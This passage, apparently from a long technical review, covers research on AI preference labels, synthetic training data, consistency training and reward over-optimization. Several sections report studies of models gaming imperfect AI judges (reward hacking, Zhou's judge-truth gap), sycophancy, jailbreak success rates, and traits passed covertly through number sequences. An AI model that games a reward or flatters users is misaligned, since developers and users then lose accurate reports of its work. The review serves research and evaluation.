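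How much label errors matter also depends on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a small classifier that labels preference pairs using a language model's internal activations. Four people compared policies trained on its labels with policies trained on 50,000 original labels from HH-RLHF. They preferred the policies trained on the classifier's labels more often when the training method was IPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) designed to overfit less. With DPO itself, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, they more often preferred the policies trained on the original labels. Each result is based on 250 comparisons.

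Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF, which uses no reward model. Instead, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities, so probabilities of 50% for a 7, 30% for an 8 and 20% for a 6 give a score of 7.1. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as training changes how the model answers. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same, and the trained version still beat the original 66% of the time.

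Combining AI and human labels did not help. A summarization policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the theory, in which simply pooling the labels does little to correct a judge's bias.

### Judging answers or writing them

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a strong model is better used to judge answers or to write example answers for training. Developers of open models at the time commonly fine-tuned on example answers from GPT-3.5 and then had the stronger GPT-4 judge pairs of answers. Sharma and colleagues repeated this procedure with several base models and usually saw a large improvement, in some cases more than 10 percentage points in win rate.

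They then trained models on example answers written by GPT-4, without the judging step. For every base model they tried, these models matched or beat the ones trained on GPT-4's judgments. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and judged the pairs, the judging added little or nothing. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had therefore come from GPT-4 being a stronger model than the one that wrote the original examples.

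Their explanation is that a judge can only choose among the answers it receives. They simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, in which the strong model's typical answer is better than about 80% of the alternatives and the weak model's is better than about 40%. Training on the judgments pushes the weak model towards the best of its own answers, but few of those are as good as the strong model's typical answer, whereas imitating the strong model moves it directly to that level.

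The model that had judged the training pairs also scored the results, using the same prompt, and no people rated them. This should have favored the models trained on its judgments, so their failure to do better is more convincing, but people might have ranked the models differently. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying the result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, whereas a language model can often write a good answer with less computation than it needs to read and compare two.

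Their result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, whose helpful-dialogue model improved while acting as its own judge and so had no stronger model to learn from. But given their result, a developer with access to a stronger model should probably have that model write example answers first, and then test whether its judgments bring any further improvement.

### How often models and people agree

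With the best prompts Lee and colleagues tested, the AI judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness, where guessing would give 50%. They compared the first figure with the 73–77% agreement among OpenAI's human raters. That comparison favours the AI judge, because they counted only summary pairs on which the human rater had been very confident.

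How a developer asks for the judgment can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 1,000 pairs from each of the same three kinds of data. Each model either picked the better answer or scored the two answers separately, in which case the answer with the higher score counted as its choice.

| Judge and method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
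|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, separate scores | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, picking one | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4, separate scores | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4, picking one | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, separate scores | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, picking one | 65.7% | 66.4% | 61.4% |

*Agreement with human labels, from He and colleagues.*

In all 28 comparisons that produced usable results, AI judges agreed with people more often when they scored each answer separately than when they picked one of the two. When GPT-4 had to pick, its agreement with people on harmlessness was little better than chance. Position bias may explain part of the gap, because He and colleagues averaged agreement over both orders of the answers, and a judge that always picked the first answer would get exactly 50%.

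People's preferences also depend on whether they are asked to rate answers or rank them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. An AI judge can therefore agree with people's rankings but disagree with their ratings.

The harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF are especially doubtful. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 21 written principles, using GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favored. Among pairs where at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other, the human label went against the principles 28.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% in another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Since Lee and colleagues trained on harmlessness labels from the same collection, their AI-label model may have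 won on that task because the human labels were poor.

GPT-4o's interpretations of the principles are no more certain than any other AI judgment, and its near-perfect score on this test means little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against the principles in 9.3% and 15.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, respectively. But the models could decline to choose, and Buyl and colleagues excluded the pairs where they did, which probably made the models look more consistent than people.

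Other public datasets have similar problems, whether AI or people labelled them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared the labels in several datasets with an independent reward model's scores. Only 70–80% of the labels matched in UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, and in HelpSteer, rated by people.

Many disagreements between AI and human labels are about whether either option is better at all. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) tests AI agents for caregiving conversations. Its AI judge disagreed with the majority of human raters on 75 of about 400 pairs. In 51 of these, people called a tie and the judge picked a narrow winner. The two chose opposite winners in only 24 pairs, or 6%. In those 24, the judge sometimes gave more credit for an explicit care strategy and attention to safety, while people sometimes preferred a more natural reply.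 A policy trained on this judge would probably sound more clinical than people like.

Ties also explain most of the gap between AI and human win rates in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). A majority of AI judges preferred the trained policy to the original in 63.3% of comparisons, while a majority of human raters did so in only 50.7%. The AI judges preferred the original in 13.3% and the human raters in 8.7%, so people called about 41% of the comparisons ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 83% of the time with the AI judges and 85% with people. Both groups preferred the trained policy, but a developer relying on the AI judges would have expected more users to notice an improvement.

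AI preference labels match human ones somewhat more often when several AI judges agree than when they disagree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, reports that AI labels matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases when three judges were unanimous and in 57.9% when they split two to one. The test covered only 100 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

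An average agreement rate can also hide a category in which the judge rarely matches human labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person and an automated judge each classified the same 105 model responses by the kind of behavior they showed. These labels describe behavior, not preferences, but the problem would be the same for either. The two agreed on 72 responses, or 69%. The judge matched 35 of the 38 responses the person labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. If a developer used this judge to reward safe help, most examples of it would be mislabelled.

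Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in specialized fields such as medicine, law and employment. AI labels' agreement with crowdworkers on Reddit summaries is weak evidence about how good those labels would be in any of these fields.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

If an AI judge's errors are concentrated in cases where it is unsure, a developer can send those cases to people and accept the AI's verdicts on the rest. The best measurements of this come from fact-checking, where verdicts can be compared with a more objective standard than preference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and crowdworkers judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They used labels from more careful human raters as the correct answers.

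The AI system searched the web and gave its verdict 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the crowdworkers' majority verdict. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers were right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts on those sentences corrected about 30 errors on balance and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so the improvement would probably be slightly smaller on new data.

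The gain is small partly because about 125 of the AI system's roughly 236 errors were among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident, so people never saw them. Routing by confidence sends people only the cases where a judge is unsure, which misses the confident mistakes that a consistent bias produces. A developer therefore still needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

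When Jain and colleagues gave the crowdworkers the search results and quotations that the AI system had found, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. When the crowdworkers also saw the system's verdict and confidence, they relied on the system too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared once the crowdworkers had more practice.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied routing to preference pairs. A language model labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels, then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Labels with strong agreement are probably right. If the reward model strongly favors the answer that the label rejects, the method reverses the label without human review. People judge pairs from between these extremes, where the right label is uncertain. The developer then retrains the reward model and repeats the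 process.

On Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues' method needed only 6–7% of the human work to produce labels about as accurate as full human labelling. Models trained on these labels outperformed models trained on the full human labels in later tasks. A likely weakness is that the reward model learns from the AI judge. If the judge always favors longer answers, the reward model will too, and the two will agree on pairs where both are wrong. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the pairs with strong agreement, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task but could easily miss a moderate bias.

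### Errors that human raters share

Most of these experiments measure AI labels by how well they match human raters' judgments, or by how much raters like the resulting model. They therefore rely on raters recognizing good performance, an assumption that Dung and Mai (2025) also identify in RLHF in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. There is direct evidence that this assumption sometimes fails. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people evaluated summaries significantly better when they could read a model's critiques, so they must have been missing things without them, even though the task was not hard for them.

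When human raters make mistakes, agreement with them can rank AI judges in the wrong order. Suppose the raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. One AI judge is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. It agrees with them when both are right (72% of pairs) or both are wrong (2%), for a total of 74%. A second judge that always makes the same choice as the raters is right only 80% of the time but agrees with them on every pair.

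Jain and colleagues found that the AI system was right on 87.7% of sentences and the crowdworkers' majority on 80.6%, so the AI system must have been right and the majority wrong on at least 7%. If the majority's labels had been the standard, those correct answers would have been counted as errors.

Win rates have the same weakness, because a rater who does not check a summary against the original post will miss invented details. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes added plausible ones, such as an age that the post never gave. They compared 70 summaries for accuracy and found no significant difference between this model and the one trained on AI labels, but a test that small could detect only a large difference.

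Averages over raters also hide disagreements between groups. If 70% of an airline's customers like short replies and 30% need detailed ones, a judge that always picks the short reply will agree with the majority every time but never with the other 30%. Hiring more raters from the same population would only confirm the majority's preference. To see the problem, the developer would have to record who gave each label and calculate the judge's agreement with each group separately.

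## Experiments on training examples written by models

A model that writes training examples is usually called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The student copies the teacher's text directly, along with any errors, habits and gaps, whereas an AI judge can only change which answers a model prefers. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of this method with AI judging suggests that the risk of copying flaws is often worth taking.

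### From seed tasks to a training set

Most pipelines still resemble *Self-Instruct*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022. They started with 175 tasks written by people, showed GPT-3 a few at a time, and had it write new tasks with answers. They added the new tasks to the pool so that later prompts could use them as examples. A program discarded malformed tasks and any worded too much like an existing one. This left about 52,000 instructions, which they used to fine-tune GPT-3 itself.

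An airline could do the same with 50 luggage questions and replies written by its staff. People would still supply the seed tasks, the instructions to the teacher model and the filter's rules.

Filters have become much stricter since then. *SKT* (2026) trains AI agents to use "skills", which are written guides to particular kinds of work. A teacher attempts each task, and a program checks that the attempt earned full marks, ended normally and opened the guide. A language model then checks that the teacher consulted each guide before the step it covers and applied it correctly. If an attempt fails either check, the teacher starts again with no information about what went wrong. The first attempt to pass both checks becomes a training example, and a task produces no example if every attempt fails. The examples are clean, but they come disproportionately from tasks the teacher already handles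 well, the weakness of strict checking that Sheen and Zhou identified in theory.

Checking the attempts doesn't help if the task itself is broken. Agents often practice in synthetic environments, such as a generated imitation of a bank's website. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that the environment caused a large share of agents' failures. Some tasks were impossible to complete, and some sites did not respond as real ones would. Training then penalizes the agent for failures it could not have avoided. After the researchers verified the environments, such failures became rare, and most of the remaining failures were the agent's own errors.

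One way to verify a generated task is to have several agents try it. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) collects six attempts per task, half of them with a hint, from a pool of 18 combinations of models and agent software. A success is evidence that the task is possible, and the success rate measures its difficulty. The attempts can also expose a faulty verifier, such as one that rejects correct work. If every agent fails, the task may be impossible or just very hard. Hints help distinguish these cases, but this filter will probably still discard some of the hardest valid tasks.

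### Aiming at what the student cannot do

Early pipelines ran much the same prompt thousands of times, which gave developers little control over the difficulty of the examples. Newer pipelines first test the model being trained, then generate tasks based on its failures.

The software company ServiceNow does this for business agents, using a system that *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, 2026) introduced in October. According to SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), the system combines an agent's failures with a stronger teacher's successful attempts to produce new tasks for the same software environment, each with a verifier. If the airline's agent keeps failing to rebook passengers with connecting flights, a system like this would generate more rebooking tasks.

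In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta (2026) used the gap between a weak model's scores and a strong model's to tune the difficulty of each question. In their first experiment, the model Kimi K2.6 read computer science papers and wrote a question about each, with a reference answer and a weighted list of marking criteria. A small model with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 397 billion each answered every question three times, and Kimi K2.6 marked the answers. A question passed only if the large model averaged at least 65%, the small model averaged below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points.

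Under this rule, a question passes if the large model scores 80% and the small model scores 45%. If the scores are 80% and 70%, the question is too easy for the small model to learn much from. If they are 55% and 20%, even the large model does poorly, so the question or its marking criteria may be wrong. When a question fails, Kimi K2.6 receives the scores and tries a different one.

Questions from a single prompt barely separated the small model from the large one, with scores of 67.7% and 69.6%. On the accepted questions, the small model scored 45.8% and the large one 77.2%. Each accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the failed rounds produced a question that was too easy.

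Kulikov and colleagues then trained the small model by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of single-prompt and tuned questions. They repeated the comparison with legal documents and with problems in mathematics and physics.

| Test | Before training | After single-prompt questions | After tuned questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, single-prompt questions | 63.0 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Computer science, tuned questions | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
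| PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Principia benchmark, mathematics and physics | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

*Average scores of the small model out of 100, from Kulikov and colleagues.*

The gains in computer science are the largest but the hardest to trust. Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions and marking criteria, supplied the reward during training and graded the final test, so the student model may partly have learned to produce answers that Kimi K2.6 scores highly.

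The single-prompt legal questions, by contrast, were too hard at first. The small model averaged 15.9%, and on many questions almost every attempt scored zero. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. If five answers all score 0, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. If they score 0, 0, 20, 30 and 50, the average is 20 and the algorithm can favor the last two. Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with an AI judge that looked for a useful spread of scores. The small model's average rose to 28.3%, and after training it scored 44.1 on PRBench-Legal, compared with 40.4 for the untrained large model.

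GPT-5 had no part in making the legal questions, so its grades are better evidence. But the tuned questions were shorter, about 900 characters instead of 1,600, which happened to match the benchmark's short prompts. The AI judge that accepted them had statistics on how models score on that benchmark. The tuned questions also came only from documents for which the procedure succeeded, while the single-prompt questions were a random sample from a larger pool. Any of these factors could explain part of the 6.4-point advantage.

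The advantage on mathematics and physics was only 0.4 points on a human-labelled benchmark. Kulikov and colleagues attribute about half of the accuracy gains from training to the student's shorter reasoning, which ran out of space less often. Combining both kinds of question doubled the training set but gave slightly worse results than using the tuned questions alone.

A second program read the question writer's failures, edited the writer's instructions, and kept an edit only if more questions passed on a separate set of papers. The pass rate rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One successful edit removed penalties from the marking criteria because they had mostly taken marks away from good answers. However, the pass rate measures how well questions separate two models, not how much a student learns from the questions.

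### A few human examples among thousands

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) compared synthetic training examples with human ones on eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same texts and a few human examples, and wrote new claims or questions with answers. Ashok and May replaced a growing share of the human examples with these synthetic ones, keeping the total number fixed, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each mixture. The test questions all came from people.

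Replacing 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones usually did little damage, but replacing the last 10% often did more damage than replacing the first 90%. Training sets of 5,000 examples were reliably better when they included 125 human examples than when they were purely synthetic.

Ashok and May also estimated how many more synthetic examples would give the same improvement as 200 human ones. For each dataset they fitted a curve to the scores of purely synthetic training sets of different sizes:

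score = a + b × log(number of synthetic examples)

The researchers then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score, and used the curve relating score to set size to estimate how large a purely synthetic set would need to be to match that score.

| Dataset | Additional synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones (median) | Synthetic examples per human one |
|---|---|---|
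| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 |

*Medians from Ashok and May. The last column divides them by 200.*

The last column also gives the break-even ratio between the price of a human example and that of a synthetic one. On WANLI, human examples are the cheaper way to get the improvement if each costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. Lambert's prices for preference judgments imply a ratio above 100. If that ratio also applied here, human examples would be worth buying only for FairyTaleQA.

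These estimates are very rough, because a small error in the score causes a large error in the number of examples. If doubling the data adds one point, misjudging the human examples' benefit by two points changes the estimate fourfold. The mean estimate for FairyTaleQA is more than seven times the median. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally and suggest that training on human data may sometimes achieve a level of performance that training on synthetic data cannot.

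The benefit of so few human examples is surprising given the theory. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the lowest reachable error depends on the square of the synthetic share, so reducing that share from 100% to 97.5% would lower the error by only 5%. A language model probably learns something from the human examples that a regression can't, such as how people phrase things. GPT-3.5's questions were longer than people's and reused more of the source text's wording.

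This could mean that the human examples taught the student the habits of particular annotators rather than the task. To check, Ashok and May trained on some of the claim-checking datasets and tested on another. Performance still fell as the synthetic share rose, so the quirks of a single dataset can't fully explain the drop. Habits that most annotators share could still contribute, but an assistant for human users may need to learn those anyway.

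The result also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. Both are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the figure of 125 may not hold for newer models. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, judges that synthetic data has largely displaced human data for example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can. In Ashok and May's tasks, however, human annotators set the standard for a correct answer. A developer can settle the question for a particular task at little expense by collecting a few hundred human examples, training with and without half of them, and testing both models on the other half.

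### What duplicate checks miss

Purely synthetic data trained worse models than human data in Ashok and May's experiments, but their data do not support repetition as the explanation. In FEVER, 20.3% of the human claims were duplicates, compared with 5.5% of the synthetic ones. In SciFact, the figures were 9.9% and zero. The synthetic questions also drew on more parts of each text, while people mostly asked about the beginning.

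A duplicate check finds identical questions, but it does not flag 5,000 differently worded questions about black suitcases. To detect that imbalance, the airline would need to sort its synthetic questions by topic and compare the proportions with those of real customers' questions. If a rare topic such as cellos is missing, the airline can request questions about it.

Lambert associates loss of variety mainly with models that train on their own unfiltered, repetitive output. The remedies he lists are human data, several different teacher models, removal of duplicates and strong filters. This agrees with the collapse theorems, in which the damage depends on what other data is in the training set.

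A student's answers can also become less varied while its scores rise. One way to detect this is to give it each problem eight times and compare its average accuracy with the share of problems it solves at least once. On the mathematics and physics benchmark, training on Kulikov and colleagues' tuned questions raised average accuracy by 1.0 points but raised the share solved at least once by only 0.4. On the largest part of the benchmark, with 1,324 problems, average accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.8% while the share solved at least once fell from 65.4% to 65.0%, a drop of about six problems that could be chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from solving familiar kinds of problem more reliably. Reinforcement learning can have this effect whoever writes the questions, so the synthetic data may not be the cause.

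### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire a trait that no filter could find in the training examples. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student on the sequences. The student named cats as its favorite animal more often than before, although the fine-tuning data contained neither the teacher's instructions nor any mention of animals.

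The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Cloud and colleagues explain mathematically that two copies of one model start with the same internal parameters, so a change that makes the teacher love cats also slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training a copy to reproduce those numbers moves its parameters toward the teacher's, which can make the copy love cats too. Training a different model on the same numbers changes its parameters in a different way.

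Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This common method freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them:

new weights = original weights + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are two narrow matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

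Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. One possible reason is that a small correction can't memorize the teacher's number patterns directly, so it reproduces them through the trait.

The student also had to see similar prompts in training and testing for the trait to show clearly. When both included the Qwen model's standard opening instructions, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. When the test left out those instructions, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. A developer who tests a model with different opening instructions from those used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

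The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. LoRA is also so widely used that an artifact of it would still matter. However, Africa and Mani (2026) planned to include subliminal learning in their experiments for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* but dropped it because they could not produce it reliably.

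Human review offers little protection here because a reviewer would see only lists of numbers. Choosing a teacher from a different model family is a simple precaution. If that isn't possible, the developer can ask the student questions unrelated to the training data before and after training, and compare the answers.

### Training a model on its own answers

In consistency training, the teacher and student are the same model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a model often answers a plain question well but goes wrong when the prompt contains a distraction. For example, it may answer an arithmetic question correctly until the user says they prefer a wrong answer. Agreeing with users when they are wrong is called sycophancy.

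The developer records the model's answer to the clean prompt, adds the distraction, and trains the model to give the same answer, so nobody has to write an ideal one. If the developer later changes the rules for good answers and retrains the model on them, the retrained model can generate new target answers that follow the new rules. Irpan and colleagues also tested a version that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its written answers.

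Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally. Training on answers to the same questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, gave worse results for almost every model tested, which supports using fresh targets. But for jailbreaks, answers from the previous generation of models sometimes worked better than fresh ones.

The written-answer version resisted jailbreaks much better than the activation version but refused more harmless prompts. On one test, it cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two jailbreak tests, the attack success rate was 5.7% with the written-answer version and 38.1% with the activation version. Averaged over two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, the written-answer version answered 75.5% and the activation version answered 88.3%. Irpan and colleagues did not include the harmless examples that developers normally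 add to prevent over-refusal, so a full training recipe would probably do better.

People still chose the clean prompts, the distractions and the filters. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. Without this filter, the method could have trained the model to comply consistently with harmful requests.

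Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested consistency training on models whose own answers were already bad. They fine-tuned seven open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, for 602 runs in total. The faults were reward hacking; emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, leads to broader bad behavior; reliance on misleading cues, such as treating any mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review as a clue to the rating; and sycophancy about users' arithmetic.

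| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change, written answers | Average change, activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Misleading cues | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

*Results from Africa and Mani. The last two columns cover the two methods that Irpan and colleagues tested.*

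The results on sycophancy conflict because the studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered clean prompts well, while Africa and Mani had already made theirs sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but made almost no difference in versions already trained as assistants. The risk is therefore greatest when developers apply the method before RLHF or similar training.

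Africa and Mani think that consistency training weakens faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. In a control experiment, they trained each model on its own most likely answers, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy about the same, which suggests that training on self-generated text suppresses unstable faults by itself and that choosing or revising the answers increases sycophancy.

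Replacing some of an 8-billion-parameter model's training answers with ones from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made reward hacking decrease less, while using answers from the original 8-billion-parameter assistant made it decrease more. In a few runs on 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training increased reward hacking, so a test on a small model may not predict the result on a large one.

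Africa and Mani also ran a general test of compliance with harmful requests, which was not directly related to any of the four faults. The models' average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who measured only the targeted fault would have counted many of those runs as successes.

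## Experiments on rewards from an AI judge

An AI judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers can still be a bad reward, because training changes the answers. Suppose the airline's judge reads 1,000 replies from an untrained assistant, and ten of them end with "our baggage team has confirmed this". The judge accepts all ten, whether or not they are correct. This flaw changes its agreement with the airline's staff by at most one percentage point, so testing that agreement would hardly reveal it. But an assistant trained against this judge can learn to end every reply with the phrase, and the judge will then accept whatever the assistant writes.

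Lee and colleagues' success with AI labels doesn't rule this out, because they chose which saved version of each policy to test and could avoid versions that had trained too long.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Over-optimization means training against an imperfect measure past the point where true quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

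The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures how much optimization helps at first and β how quickly the benefit runs out. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.74, picking the best of 150 gives the maximum of 1, and picking the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

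The fall in the gold score suggests that the judge makes errors the policy can learn to exploit, such as overrating answers that contain a certain phrase. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal size, half of every gain in the proxy score would also be a gain in the gold score, so the gold score would never go down.

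Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true score.

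### A model that rewards itself

The proxy stayed fixed in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but a judge that improved along with the policy might stay ahead of it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by having one model, Llama 2 70B, both write answers and judge them.

Training began with fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, and DPO on those pairs produced the model for the next round.

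The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of other answers also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But most of its improvement as a judge came from human feedback. Training on examples of judging that Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings had already raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

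The answers also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to score longer answers higher. Yuan and colleagues themselves compared 50 answers from each round with a baseline, without knowing which model had written which, and confirmed the improvement. They saw smaller gains in mathematics and reasoning than in writing, and left open whether reward hacking could occur. They tested the judge on a fixed set of human-ranked answers, so the test could not measure how well the judge scored answers that the model had learned to write for it.

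*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says the method's weakness is that its judge stops improving. It describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments and trains on the results.

### More convincing answers, no more correct ones

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar loop on a task with easily checked answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged each answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 new problems against an answer key that was not used in training.

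The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Zhou calls the difference between the two the judge–truth gap.

A judge passes some correct answers and some wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. So

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

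Zhou reports the separate rates for one of the three training runs. Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the true-positive rate 0.964 and the false-positive rate 0.651, which gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

This matches the measured pass rate. After training, the true-positive rate was almost the same, but the false-positive rate had risen to 0.906. With the average accuracy of 0.202, the formula gives

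0.202 × 0.965 + 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.918

The average over all three runs was 0.938, and this run showed the least inflation. Nearly all of the increase comes from wrong answers that the judge now accepts.

These answers were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes, and they were shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the ones the judge accepted and kept everything else the same, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The earlier change in the gap was therefore caused by the judge's reward, not by DPO.

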